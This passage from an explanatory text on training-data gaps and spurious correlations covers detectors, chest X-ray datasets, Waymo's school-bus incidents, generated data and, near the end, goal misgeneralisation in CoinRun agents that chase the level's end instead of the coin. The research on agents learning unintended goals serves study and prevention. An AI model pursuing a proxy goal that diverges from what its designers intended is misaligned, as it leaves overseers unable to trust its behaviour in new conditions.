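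### A repair that teaches the detector to recognise a camera

The invented dataset of 10,000 image crops needs 4,500 more crops in each of its two under-sampled cells to make all four cells equal in size. Suppose the original crops came from camera A, and the team films the new pedestrians with camera B and the new empty crossings with camera A.

| Cell | Camera A | Camera B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
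| Pedestrian, crossing | 4,750 | 0 | 4,750 |
| Pedestrian, no crossing | 250 | 4,500 | 4,750 |
| No pedestrian, crossing | 4,750 | 0 | 4,750 |
| No pedestrian, no crossing | 4,750 | 0 | 4,750 |
| Total | 14,500 | 4,500 | 19,000 |

The crossing alone no longer predicts the label. But every camera-B image shows a pedestrian, compared with 34.5% of the camera-A images. A rule that reports a pedestrian for every camera-B image and no others is right on 14,000 of the 19,000 images, or 73.7%. The COVID-19 X-ray models had a similar problem because their positive and negative images came from different sources.

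The repair may not even help the people it was meant for. Pedestrians still appear in only 250 of the 5,000 camera-A images without a crossing, or 5%. If the network can recognise the camera, and body shape is 90% reliable as in the earlier example, a visible person in one of these images gets a probability of only 32%. The most accurate classifier using all three cues scores 93.7% and misses all 250 of these people. The 4,500 new pictures of people therefore make no difference away from crossings if the cars on the road carry camera A, and if they carry camera B, the classifier reports a pedestrian in every image.

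### Every source supplies every label

The standard remedy in experimental design is to cross the factors, so that every value of one occurs with every value of the other. For example, a farmer comparing two fertilisers uses both in every field, because otherwise a difference in soil could look like a difference between fertilisers. In a training set, each source should supply each label, in similar proportions, within every cell.

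Balancing the labels within each camera is not enough, because the link between crossings and pedestrians can still differ from one camera to the other. Suppose the team splits each batch of 4,500 equally between the cameras. Half of each camera's images now show a pedestrian, so the camera alone does not predict the label. But camera B has filmed only people away from crossings and crossings without people, so none of its images with a crossing show a pedestrian. In camera A's images, 65.5% of those with a crossing show a pedestrian, compared with 34.5% of those without a crossing.

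A fully crossed design has camera A fill both thin cells and camera B film the same number of images, say 1,000, in all four. Then

P(pedestrian | crossing, camera) = 50%

for every combination of crossing and camera. This takes 13,000 new images instead of 9,000, and 2,000 of them go into cells that already had plenty.

Crossing deals only with factors the team has listed, and a long list soon needs too many combinations. Experimenters use randomisation for everything else. The team draws lots to decide which car, driver and camera goes to which street on which day, so that its habits cannot link any of them to a label.

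Randomisation balances conditions only on average, so a small number of filming days can easily be uneven. If a team randomly assigns five of ten days to filming people and the other five to filming empty streets, and it rains on two of the ten, there is a 44% chance that both wet days have the same label. Filming both labels every day, which experimenters call blocking, avoids this whatever the weather.

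Some sources cannot supply one of the labels. An archive of accident footage, for example, may always show a person. Weighting cannot correct this, because there are no examples of the missing combination to weight. The team can take the same kind of camera back to the same streets when they are empty, or leave the archive out of training and use it to measure how many people the detector misses. If camera A is no longer available to film the cells with too few examples, the team can film all four cells with camera B and keep 250 old crops from each cell.

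### Adding a second hospital's X-rays

In *When More is Less*, Compton, Zhang and colleagues (2023) measured how often adding a data source does harm. They used four public collections of chest X-rays, with 100,000 to 243,000 images each, and nine labels such as pneumonia. For each label, they compared a network trained on one collection with a network trained on that collection and one other. This made 108 comparisons (four starting collections, three possible additions and nine labels), and they trained each network three times.

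The team measured worst-cell accuracy, which is the lowest accuracy among four cells (patients with and without the disease at each of the two hospitals). The team tested both networks on the same images, which came from both hospitals. These conditions favoured adding data because the new images came from one of the test hospitals. Even so, worst-cell accuracy fell in 47 of the 108 comparisons, or 43%. When the team kept the number of training images constant, it fell in 51%.

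Compton and colleagues attribute the losses to a correlation between disease and source that the merger creates. Edema, or fluid in the lungs, appears in 26.01% of the images from one collection, CheXpert, and 1.23% of those from another, PadChest. In a merged dataset, about 98% of the images with edema would come from CheXpert, compared with 59% of the images without it. A network can easily recognise the source. One network identified which of four collections an X-ray came from 73% of the time using a square of 8 by 8 pixels at the centre of the image, compared with 25% for guessing.

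To find out whether the disease models used this clue, the team looked at how accuracy changed for different groups of patients. Guessing the disease from the hospital gives the right answer for sick patients at the hospital with more disease and healthy patients at the other. In 37 of the 47 declines, accuracy rose for these two groups and fell for the other two. Better use of real signs of disease should not lower accuracy for any of the four groups, so this is good evidence of a shortcut.

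The shortcut may not explain the whole loss. Adding a hospital with little disease also makes the disease rarer in the dataset as a whole, and a network trained on such data tends to report it less often everywhere. That alone could lower accuracy for sick patients. The harm was generally greater when the added hospital had less disease, which fits both explanations. Worst-cell accuracy was also very low to begin with (a median of 0.16 for pneumonia).

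The team then balanced the merged data by discarding healthy patients' images from the hospital with less disease until the two hospitals' disease rates matched. Balancing was better than leaving the merged data unbalanced in 45 of the 47 cases where adding a hospital had made the result worse, but the two hospitals together beat the single one in only 33 of those. Balancing made the result worse in 26 of the 61 comparisons where adding a hospital had helped, probably because it discarded useful images. Balancing this way both removes the correlation and makes the disease more common overall, so its success doesn't distinguish between the two explanations either.

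Balancing failed most often for atelectasis, a partial collapse of the lung, even though the hospital could be identified less reliably from that model's features than from the others' (93% against 99%). Compton and colleagues connect this with earlier theory. If the hospital can't be identified perfectly from an image, hospital and disease can still be correlated among images that look alike, even when the dataset is balanced overall.

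The effect of adding a second hospital also depended on the disease. It nearly always helped for an enlarged heart but rarely for pneumonia. Compton and colleagues suggest that the heart is easier to judge, so the network relies less on the hospital as a cue. This agrees with the log-odds example, in which a more reliable view of the body outweighed a missing crossing.

These experiments used one kind of network, and the team decided when to stop training based on a score that didn't account for hospital. Using worst-cell accuracy instead might have avoided some of the losses. The 43% figure is therefore an estimate for routinely merging X-ray collections, and the figure for other kinds of data could be very different.

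### Choosing a source by its similarity

An engineer choosing among data sources would like to know which one to add before paying for it. In *The Data Addition Dilemma*, Shen, Raji and Chen (2024) studied this choice for models that predict deaths in intensive care. They tested three types of model on data from 12 American hospitals, with 1,500 patient stays per hospital for training and 400 for testing.

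With the simplest type, adding data from hospital 443 raised the AUC at hospital 243 by 0.08 but lowered it at hospital 420 by 0.01. To predict such differences, the team trained a classifier to tell two hospitals' records apart and used its confidence as a measure of the distance between the hospitals. Models trained at one hospital tended to do worse at more distant ones, with a correlation of −0.30. Differences in the patients' age, race, sex or death rates were not significantly related to performance.

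The team then used the distance to choose three hospitals whose data they would add. The model for hospital 199 had an AUC of 0.842 when trained on that hospital's own data. Adding data from the three closest hospitals raised the AUC to 0.855, adding data from the three most distant lowered it to 0.826, and adding a mixture from all the hospitals left it at 0.842.

The distance is a weak guide, since a correlation of −0.30 accounts for only about 9% of the variation. It also does not test for unintended correlations. The result was almost the same whether or not the classifier had data on which patients had died, so the distance is of little use in predicting whether a hospital would become a clue to the outcome. Choosing sources by distance also favours those that resemble what the team already has, and these are the least likely to fill a gap. For example, a team that lacks night scenes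 gains little from daytime footage of a similar city.

The results for subgroups of patients were less consistent. At hospital 443, adding the three closest hospitals raised accuracy in the worst subgroup from 0.583 to 0.833. At hospital 199, worst-subgroup accuracy fell from 0.750 to 0.500, even though the AUC had improved. Shen and colleagues think small samples probably explain the reversal. A team can still learn from a pilot by adding a small batch from the new source, retraining and comparing the error in each cell, if it has enough test examples in the cells it cares about.

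### Targeted drives, active learning and the fleet loop

Practitioners often choose data informally. Those interviewed for *An investigation of challenges encountered when specifying training data and runtime monitors* described "grown habits" that nobody had properly documented. One engineer was required to collect data in varying weather and wondered what the requirement meant.

A more deliberate method is to plan drives around the data requirements that haven't yet been met. Abbaspour and colleagues describe this as a sequence of decisions that should cover the missing conditions in as few kilometres as possible. If one street scene in 1,000 is foggy, a team would have to record about half a million scenes in ordinary driving to get 500 with fog. It would need far fewer if it drove when fog was forecast. But fog is common around dawn, when few people are out, so the data from these drives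 could correlate fog with empty streets. The team should also film people in fog and return to the same roads on clear mornings.

In active learning, engineers run the model on a large pool of unlabelled images and pay people to label the ones it is least certain about. Whether this finds images from the thin cells depends on what the model has already learnt. The ideal classifier for the 10,000 crops, which used both body shape and the crossing, gave 1,400 crops a probability of 32% or 68% and was nearly certain about the rest. In a new pool with the same proportions, 32% of the uncertain crops would come from the thin cells, compared with 5% of the whole pool.

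However, if the model has learnt to recognise only the crossing, it gives every crop a probability of 95% or 5%, depending on whether a crossing is present. It gives a road without a crossing the same probability whether or not a person is on it, so choosing crops by uncertainty is no better than choosing at random. Active learning is therefore least useful where the shortcut is strongest. It also deliberately changes the proportions of the data, so engineers need a separate random sample to estimate how often the detector fails on the road.

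Cars already on the road can supply more examples. Engineers identify wrong predictions or labels in the working system, send them back for relabelling, retrain the model and install the new version. Abbaspour and colleagues call this loop a data flywheel and argue that repeating it steadily improves both the model and the data.

The loop finds only errors that a person or device can flag, such as a passenger, a second sensor or a camera outside the car. Suppose a fleet's detectors raise 1,000 false alarms and miss 1,000 people. Passengers report half of the false alarms, because they notice the car braking for no reason. Only 5% of the missed people are discovered, because most were standing on the pavement and the error had no visible effect. The engineers receive 500 images without a pedestrian and 50 with one, although the two errors were equally common. Retraining on these images could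 make the detector more likely to miss people.

The returned images can also add a correlation between camera and label. If they come from a new car model with a different camera, 91% of that camera's images show no pedestrian. To prevent this, engineers can ask the same cars for a random sample of ordinary images, have people label them, and include enough images with each label. The random sample can also reveal errors that nobody noticed at the time. Engineers still need a measure of variety to decide which images to keep, but the practitioners interviewed said they lacked one.

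### Waymo and stopped school buses

The robotaxi company Waymo collected data for a specific problem after its cars repeatedly passed stopped school buses in Austin, Texas. State law requires drivers to stop while a bus shows its red lights for children getting on or off. According to FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses*, cameras on the buses record suspected offences, a contractor filters the footage, and the school district's police decide whether to issue a citation. By January 2026, this process had recorded 24 violations by Waymo cars since the start of the school year. The bus cameras can catch an offence that the car treated as normal driving.

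Waymo's explanation concerns the car's decisions. The company recalled the software in 3,067 vehicles in December 2025. According to its filing with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US regulator of vehicle safety, the cars had a feature that kept them from obstructing buses and other priority vehicles (*Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084*, 2025). A software release dated 20 August changed how the cars predicted other road users' behaviour. After that, when a car was stopping for a school bus, the software could classify the car as an obstruction and make it drive on. Waymo installed a correction between 5 and 17 November.

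The filing does not mention training data. The new prediction method may have included a retrained model, and that model may have been trained on too few examples of stopped school buses, but neither follows from Waymo's account. In CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*, the company says its cars safely handle thousands of encounters with school buses every week, so any shortage of examples probably involved something narrower, such as a particular pattern of lights.

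The software release may not explain every violation either. *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) reports nine violations in Atlanta since May 2025. If any of those happened before the August release, they must have had another cause.

*Why are Waymo vehicles failing to stop for school buses?* (Lung and Carlson, 2026) reports that Waymo met the Austin school district in December to discuss "data collection of various light patterns and conditions". In a January statement, the company said it was reviewing what it had learnt, but not whether it had trained a model on the recordings. If the recordings were used for training, they would also need to show the same buses in the same places with their lights off and their stop arms folded. Otherwise a network might learn to associate the location with stopping.

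Further violations on 11, 13 and 19 December and 12 January cannot show whether the collection helped, because some may have happened before it and Waymo may not yet have used the recordings. The January case also involved a human error. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) reports that the car stopped and asked a remote assistant whether it was facing a school bus with active signals. The assistant wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past. More training images might have made the remote check unnecessary, but the preliminary report contains no evidence on this, and NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause.

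In November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to determine whether the correction was adequate and what caused the later incidents. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents the regulator identified came after Waymo finished installing the correction. Waymo says it has made significant improvements and has received no citations since March, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026). Any improvement could have come from new training data, other software changes or better answers from remote assistants. To measure the effect of the data, Waymo would have to compare models trained with and without the new recordings while leaving the rest of the system unchanged.

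## Filling gaps with simulated and generated data

Some scenes a detector needs to learn from are too dangerous or too rare to film, such as a child running in front of a fast car, but engineers can generate images of them. Abbaspour and colleagues describe synthetic data as a way to produce rare and hazardous driving scenes in large numbers and at a lower cost. It also lets engineers set each attribute separately. On real streets people gather at crossings, but a program can put a person on an empty road, or leave a crossing empty, as often as the engineers like. This could both fill the cells with few examples among the 10,000 invented crops and remove the correlation, provided that the network cannot distinguish the new images from photographs.

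### Augmentation

The simplest technique, data augmentation, alters existing images in ways that should not affect the label. Each time an image comes up in training, a program applies a random change, such as mirroring, cropping or a colour shift, and gives the network the result with the original label.

Augmentation can weaken a correlation that involves a property it changes. If one hospital's tissue slides are pinker than another's and more often show cancer, colour helps predict the label. Shifting the colours of every slide at random makes colour a less reliable predictor. The program has to treat all the slides alike, because recolouring only the under-sampled combinations of colour and label would leave a trace that predicts the label. Augmentation cannot add new content. Mirroring the 250 crops of people away from crossings gives 500 crops of the same people, and mirroring a crop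 that shows a crossing does not remove the crossing.

*Generative models improve fairness of medical classifiers under distribution shifts* (Ktena, Wiles et al., 2024) compared simple augmentation with generated images. One task was to detect breast cancer that had spread to the lymph nodes, using tissue images from five hospitals with different staining. The model that did best on a hospital left out of training used both generated images and colour shifts. In relative terms, it was 48.5% more accurate than a model with no augmentation, but only 3.2% more accurate than one with colour shifts alone. Colour shifts alone must therefore have raised accuracy by about 44%, most of the gain.

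Augmentation does not help every group equally. For skin photographs in the same study, heavier augmentation helped the model find high-risk conditions but widened the performance gap between the sexes.

### Simulation with domain randomisation

A simulator builds each scene from three-dimensional models. It selects the person, position and lighting, then renders the image. It also records which pixels belong to the person, so nobody has to draw bounding boxes by hand.

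Rendered images differ from photographs, and a network may learn details that exist only in the simulator. Domain randomisation is meant to prevent this. Engineers choose wide ranges for properties that should not matter, such as textures, lighting and camera angle, and the simulator draws each property at random for every scene, independently of the label. If the ranges are wide enough, real images should differ from the simulated ones no more than the simulated ones differ from one another.

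Tobin and colleagues (2017), in *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks from Simulation to the Real World*, trained a network on simulated images with unrealistic random textures. It could then locate real objects on a table to within about 1.5 centimetres. The objects were simple geometric shapes, which are much easier to model than people in coats. Randomization also removes correlations only for the properties that the engineers chose to vary.

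### SMIRK, a detector trained in a simulator

SMIRK is an open-source emergency braking system that a Swedish team built under AMLAS, the University of York's method for safety cases. It runs only in a simulator. When the radar finds an object that the car would hit within four seconds, a neural network checks the camera image for a pedestrian. The operational design domain (ODD) is deliberately limited to a rural road in clear daylight, with no other traffic and at most one pedestrian.

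*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* adapts the data requirements that Gauerhof and colleagues wrote for pedestrian crossings. It removes the word "sufficient" from the completeness requirements and asks, for example, for all distances from 10 to 100 metres. A script then turns the requirements into a grid of scenarios. Pedestrians cross from either side at four speeds, seven angles and ten distances in 560 scenarios, and walk along the road in another 56. Using each of eight pedestrian figures from the simulator's catalogue in these 616 scenarios gives 4,928. A further 100 scenarios show a sphere, cube, cone, pyramid or cylinder crossing the road, for which the car should not brake.

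The team trained the detector on three adult figures and kept three others (a businesswoman, a child and a construction worker) for independent verification, so the detector could not pass by memorising the figures it was trained on. The team also trained an anomaly check that rejects images unlike the training data.

| Requirement | Limit | Detector alone | With anomaly check |
|---|---|---|---|
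| Correct detections within 80 m | at least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Missed pedestrians within 50 m | at most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False positives per image within 80 m | at most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |

The detector needed the anomaly check to meet the limit on false positives. About half of the false positives were pyramids, and the rest were mostly children whose bounding boxes fitted poorly. But the check also caused 2,762 more misses across the verification data, and 2,546 of these (92%) were images of the construction worker. His clothing may have differed too much from that of the three adults in the training data, in which case the anomaly check had the same gap as that data.

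In tests of the whole system, the car braked at the first opportunity in all 25 scenarios with a pedestrian and avoided a collision in 23. In the other two, the person started only 15 or 20 metres away. The car never braked for the simple shapes.

These results provide little evidence about real roads, mainly because the simulator contains only what somebody scripts. About 98% of the training images contained a pedestrian, and the only other objects were cylinders. Without the cylinders, every object on the road would have been a person, which is an unintended correlation. The team found that the detector needed the cylinders in its training images to distinguish people from simple shapes, and it still mistook some pyramids for people. Real roads also have dustbins, lampposts and statues, which were absent from the training images. The tests of "occluded" pedestrians covered people partly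 outside the picture, not people behind parked vans.

The team warns against using SMIRK in a real vehicle and has not systematically analysed how the safety case would carry over to one. It expects the system requirements to transfer but says the work on data and deployment would change the most. SMIRK is a good example of how to trace a dataset from its requirements to its test results, but its detection rates apply only to the simulator.

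### Counterfactual editing

Counterfactual editing starts from a real example and changes one attribute. In a crop of a person at a crossing, an editing program paints plain road over the stripes and leaves the person and the label unchanged. In a crop without a crossing, it adds one. If engineers edit a copy of each of the 10,000 crops this way, they have 20,000 crops, with 5,000 in every cell. Each original and its copy have the same label, so the crossing no longer helps to predict it. The dataset still contains the same people, so a shortage of winter coats would remain.

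An early experiment with text did the opposite, changing the label and keeping the rest. For *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data* (2019), Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton paid people to reverse the verdicts of film reviews with as few changes as possible. A rewritten review of a horror film still described a horror film, so genre no longer predicted the verdict across the two versions. One network trained on the original reviews correctly classified about 79% of new originals but only about 56% of their rewritten versions. Training on both kinds of review largely closed the gap.

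The method has had mixed results since then. Joshi and He (2022), in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, found that it can keep a model from learning useful features that the editors did not change, and can even strengthen existing unintended correlations. People tend to make similar edits, and a model can learn to rely on those alone.

Editing an image can also change more than the engineers intended. Removing a crossing might blur the person's feet, and the person will still be walking side-on to the car, as people on crossings do. Traces of editing can also become a clue that a pedestrian is present. Of the edited crops without a crossing, 95% show a pedestrian, because they were all made from crops with a crossing. Engineers can prevent this by also repainting a patch of road in the original crops, so that every crop has traces of editing.

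### Images from generative models

A generative model can produce an entirely new image. Most current image generators are diffusion models, which learn to remove noise from images. To generate an image, the model starts with random noise and removes it in many small steps, guided by a text prompt or a label such as "pedestrian, no crossing". Engineers can generate the same number of images for every cell, then train a detector on them, usually together with real images.

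Ktena and colleagues followed this procedure with medical images. They kept each disease as common as in the real data but generated equal numbers of images for each patient group. For chest X-rays, they trained the generator and the classifier on one collection and tested the classifier on another. The average AUC rose by 5.2% in relative terms, and the gap between the sexes fell by 44.6%.

The improvement was larger for skin photographs. The team limited the labelled training images of one sex to 100. Adding generated images raised the share of high-risk conditions that the classifier found by 27.3% on similar patients and by 63.5% on an Australian dataset, where the gap between the sexes became 7.5 times smaller. However, the generator had also learnt from unlabelled images from the Australian population and one in Colombia, so some of the improvement may have come from this additional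 real data. The X-ray result is better evidence that generation itself helps, because the generator had no images from the second collection.

*Diffusion-synthesized Chest X-rays improve fairness and diagnostic performance* also reports smaller gaps after training on generated images. The difference in AUC between racial groups was 0.013 to 0.014 for two models trained this way, compared with 0.030 to 0.075 for models trained on real images. The evidence on age is weaker because both models had a gap of 0.017, which is within the range of 0.011 to 0.036 for models trained on real images.

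### Networks that recognise generated images

Suppose engineers generate 4,500 crops for each thin cell of the invented dataset, so that all four cells have 4,750. The crossing alone no longer predicts the label, but the crossing and the image's source (real or generated) together still do.

| Share of crops that show a pedestrian | Crossing in view | No crossing in view |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 95% | 5% |
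| Generated crops | 0% | 100% |

A network that can recognise generated images could follow the crossing rule for photographs and the opposite rule for generated crops. It would be right on 18,500 of the 19,000 crops, or 97.4%. In the car every image comes from a camera, so the network would use only the crossing rule and miss everyone away from crossings. The generator has the same effect as the second camera in the earlier example.

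Qraitem, Saenko and Plummer (2023), in *From Fake to Real*, proved that no choice of generated images can remove this problem. Adding generated crops does not change the photographs, in which a pedestrian appears in 95% of those with a crossing and 5% of those without. These shares cannot both equal the share in the whole dataset, so knowing whether an image has a crossing and whether it is a photograph or generated always reveals something about the label. The theorem does not prove that a network will use this information, and it assumes that the engineers keep all the photographs.

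Qraitem and colleagues keep the sources apart by training the network first on generated images, with equal numbers in every cell, and then on real images alone. Each stage uses only one source, so learning to tell real images from generated ones doesn't improve the network's performance in training. The team compared this method with others on SpuCo Animals, a dataset in which at least 95% of the images of each kind of dog or bird have one type of background.

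| Training data | Worst-cell accuracy | Average over cells |
|---|---|---|
| Real images only | 30.6% | 68.1% |
| Generated images only | 51.2% | 77.0% |
| Real images plus a balanced generated set | 48.9% | 76.8% |
| Real images with the thin cells filled | 59.5% | 75.6% |
| Real images first, then generated | 59.6% | 82.8% |
| Generated images first, then real | 72.6% | 83.4% |

Mixing real and generated images was still much better than using real images alone, so the shortcut reduced the benefit but did not cancel it. Other evidence suggests the mixed models treated the two sources differently. Their internal features formed separate clusters for real and generated images, and heat maps highlighted flaws in generated dogs, such as a paw with three toes. The maps come from a few examples and are weaker evidence than the accuracies.

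Separating the sources may not be the only reason for the improvement. On a set of celebrity faces, worst-cell accuracy was 58.9% without generated images and 82.3% after training first on balanced generated images. When the generated images had the same imbalance as the real ones, it was 69.6%. Nearly half of the gain therefore came without balancing, perhaps because the network had more images to learn from. The network can also relearn the old correlation in the second stage. Qraitem and colleagues used Group DRO in that stage, which gives more weight to the cell with the highest loss, and this raised worst-cell accuracy by about three points on average.

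Moroianu, Bluethgen and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Performance, Robustness, and Fairness of Radiographic AI Models*, found a similar advantage for chest X-rays. They generated 565,154 images and had about 66,000 real ones. Across five test collections, the AUC rose by an average of 6.5% when they trained on the generated images first, compared with 2.7% when they mixed generated and real images. On one collection the methods were about equal. The team did not test whether the mixed model had learnt to recognise generated images, so the result is stronger evidence that training on generated images first helps than that it helps for this reason.

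When the classifier was trained on generated images first, it needed fewer than 10,000 real images to match one trained on all 66,000. However, the generator had learnt from the full real training set, so this does not mean that a hospital could manage with 10,000.

The effect on patient groups varied. Differences between groups defined by sex and age shrank by about a quarter on one collection but grew by 6.8% on another. Differences by sex and race did not change on images from the hospital that supplied the training data.

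### Gaps and correlations in the generator

A generator may itself have been trained on too few examples of the content it is meant to supply. The X-ray generator had 45,102 real images of White patients and 2,452 of Asian patients. Moroianu and colleagues requested 155,928 images for each racial group. They used other networks to check whether each new image matched the requested sex, race and age, and discarded a request after repeated failures. For Asian patients, 37% of requests failed, leaving 97,903 images, while the failure rate for each of the other groups was below 0.2%.

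A shortage of real images cannot fully explain the difference, because almost all the generated images of Hispanic patients passed even though there were only 5,521 real ones. The network that classified race may have contributed, since it can reject a good image or accept a bad one.

The X-ray team also tried to change one attribute at a time. For each radiologist's report, it requested an image for every combination of two sexes and four racial groups, so sex and race were not correlated with disease in the requests. But the automatic check did not cover disease, so if changing the patient's race also removed the signs of a collapsed lung, the image could pass with the wrong label. Age stayed within five years of the original, so this method did not break correlations between age and disease.

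Generators trained on web images introduce correlations of their own. If most web pictures of pedestrians show a crossing, a prompt for a pedestrian may also produce a crossing. Qraitem and colleagues warn that Stable Diffusion, the generator they used, is known to have biases. They also warn that such models sometimes fail to combine the things a prompt asks for, which is a problem because filling a thin cell requires an unusual combination.

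An image can also match the request and still be too typical. For example, ten thousand generated images of people on mobility scooters would be enough to fill a gap by count, but they might all show the same scooter. Ktena and colleagues warn that a generator may reproduce only part of a group's real variety, or depict a condition wrongly and so teach the classifier to make confident mistakes.

### Testing generated images against real ones

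A common measure of the difference between real and generated images is the Fréchet inception distance (FID). A network trained on everyday photographs turns each image into a list of features, and the formula compares their averages, μ, and their covariances, Σ:

FID = |μ_real − μ_gen|² + Tr(Σ_real + Σ_gen − 2(Σ_real Σ_gen)^½).

An FID of zero means that the feature means and covariances of the real and generated images match. Moroianu and colleagues report 76.8 for their generator and 96.1 for its predecessor. FID is a poor guide to rare content. If 1% of the generated images are wrong in the same way, by a distance d, the mean moves by 0.01d and the squared distance between the means grows by only 0.0001d². A deliberately balanced set also scores worse for differing from unbalanced real data. Engineers should therefore compare real and generated images within each cell, if they have enough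 real ones.

Generated images can also be checked with classifiers trained on real images. Such classifiers identified sex with 100% accuracy and race with 98% on the X-ray generator's output, compared with 97% and 95% on real images. Their AUC for disease was only 0.81, compared with 0.88 on real images. The generated X-rays thus seem to show the patient's sex and race more clearly than real ones do, and disease less clearly. This is worrying because the generated data is meant to stop a classifier from relying on demographic cues.

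Experts can judge generated images directly. In the preprint of the skin study, *Generative models improve fairness of medical classifiers under distribution shifts* (2023), three dermatologists each rated 488 generated photographs. They considered about half good enough for a diagnosis. Their first diagnosis matched the intended condition 56% of the time, compared with 54% for dermatologists who rated real photographs. The similar scores are encouraging, but the raters varied widely. The training data also had fewer than 50 melanomas, and producing a recognisable melanoma doesn't show that the generator can produce the full range of them.

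The most useful test is to train a model with the generated images and measure its errors on real images in each cell. On SpuCo Animals, the network trained on real images with the thin cells filled had a worst-cell accuracy of 68.7% on generated images and 59.5% on real ones, so testing on generated images would have overstated its worst-cell accuracy on real ones. A team with only 250 real crops of people away from crossings should keep some for testing, even though it also needs these crops most for training.

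### Driving world models

A driving world model generates video by predicting the next frames from the previous ones and the car's actions. Engineers can alter the steering, the weather or another driver's behaviour and see a possible outcome. The British company Wayve introduced GAIA-1 in 2023 and, in 2025, GAIA-2, which generates several camera views at once. In February 2026, Waymo announced a world model built on Genie 3, a general-purpose model from Google DeepMind. Waymo says the model produces both camera and lidar data and can simulate events its cars have almost never met, such as a tornado or an elephant on the road.

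These are developers' claims about what the models can depict. Nvidia's researchers also tested the effect on training. They used Cosmos-Drive-Dreams (2025) to turn labelled drives into videos with different weather and light, and reported better detection of lanes and objects after adding these videos to the training data. This result is more informative than a convincing video, but it comes from the developer, and none of these examples is an independent measurement of how much generated video reduces errors in rare scenes on real roads.

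Generated driving data also has to be accurate for every sensor. The SMIRK team gave every pedestrian the same radar signature and used another for all simple shapes, and acknowledged that more realistic signatures might have changed the results. A world model that generates a convincing image of an elephant could still produce the wrong lidar reflections for it, and a car that combines camera and lidar data might learn from the mismatch.

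An independent test could compare two detectors, one trained with generated scenes of people stepping out from behind vans and the other with the same amount of additional ordinary footage. It would run both on real recordings of such scenes that were not used to train either the detectors or the generator. There may be too few recordings of rarer events, such as an elephant on the road, to run this test.

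## The same two faults in language models and learning agents

A pedestrian detector has one task, and its ODD limits where it must perform that task. Developers of a general-purpose assistant have no ODD to give them a list of attributes for building cells, because people ask a language model (a network trained to predict text) for poems, tax advice and working software.

The data also come in more forms. Developers first train the model on a huge body of text (pretraining), then on smaller datasets (fine-tuning). Some of these smaller datasets contain written examples of good answers (demonstrations), and others record which of two answers people preferred. In reinforcement learning, the model tries behaviours and a program gives it a numerical reward when it does well. Any of these forms of data can lack relevant content, and the reward can coincide with something irrelevant to the task.

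### The coin at the end of the level

The clearest example comes from CoinRun, a video game that *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced to measure how well trained agents cope with unfamiliar levels. A character starts at the left end of a level and has to get past obstacles to reach a coin. The only reward comes from collecting the coin. A program can generate any number of different levels, but the coin is at the far right in all of them.

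Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on game levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end, then moved it to random places. The agents still got past the obstacles, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. The team calls this goal misgeneralisation, where an agent remains capable in new conditions but pursues a different goal from the one its designers rewarded. The reward was correct, but agents could earn it in training by learning either to get the coin or to go right.

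Both faults are present in their extreme form. The coin's position correlates perfectly with the end of the level, and no training level has the coin elsewhere. Neither reweighting the data nor adding more levels of the same kind can supply the missing examples. *CoinRun* (2023) reports that an agent trained on 100,000 levels got the coin in 59.13% of levels where it was placed at random. A baseline agent got it in 55.50%, because the coin often lies on the way. The trained agent may have done 3.63 points better only because it was better at avoiding monsters and lava.

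When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels, the agents missed it much less often, and more randomisation helped further. If an agent that ignores the coin still gets it in 55% of the altered levels, it loses 45% of the reward in those levels, or only 0.9% of the total. That small loss can still be enough to change the agent's behaviour, because an agent that follows the coin can collect the reward in every level, whereas body shape indicated the right answer in only 90% of the image crops.

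The 2% figure does not apply to other tasks. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost 20% of the level could then find them anywhere. In a maze game, Langosco and colleagues placed the reward, a piece of cheese, somewhere in a region at the upper right corner. The agents kept using the corner as a guide until that region was quite large.

Another maze experiment shows that training data may not identify the goal the designers intend. The team rewarded an agent for reaching a yellow line, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It went to the gem in 89% of 102 trials. This is a failure only if the designers wanted it to seek lines rather than yellow objects, and the yellow line in the training mazes fit either goal.

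One set of levels can produce two different wrong rules in the same agent. The training method used one network to choose actions and another, the critic, to estimate future reward. In CoinRun, the critic gave its highest values to positions next to the wall at the end of the level, whether or not a coin was there. When the team made the wall permeable, the agent went through it and kept moving right in all 114 trials in which it reached the wall.

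Langosco and colleagues also offer a formal test to separate a wrong goal from plain incompetence. They compare the probability of the agent's path, τ, under two explanations, one in which it pursues some goal and one in which it follows a fixed rule without a goal. Goal misgeneralisation occurs when

reward in the new setting is low, and p_agent(τ) > p_device(τ) on average.

In a small grid world, an agent that went to the goal's old location had a negative log-probability of 14.1 under the first explanation and 30 under the second (lower means more probable). For an agent that got stuck, the figures were 72 and 69. The team acknowledges that these probabilities quickly become impossible to compute in larger environments.

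### Sentence patterns that stand in for a subject

Text contains many correlations that readers never notice. In *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) studied sequences of parts of speech, such as "adverb, verb, name, verb", the pattern of "Where is Paris located?" If most questions about geography follow one pattern, a model can learn to base its answers on the pattern and the name, and too little on the question's meaning.

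To test this, the team fine-tuned three sizes of OLMo-2, an open language model, on 21,606 artificial examples. Each kind of fact, such as a person's birthplace or a film's genre, had its own sentence pattern. The team then asked about the same facts using either the usual pattern or one from another subject. The table shows the share of correct completions for the largest model.

| Wording | Usual pattern | Another subject's pattern |
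|---|---|---|
| As in training | 94% | 40% |
| Key words replaced by synonyms | 93% | 42% |
| Key words replaced by antonyms | 93% | 56% |
| Random words of the same parts of speech | 13% | 24% |
| Paraphrase with a different structure | 84% | 50% |

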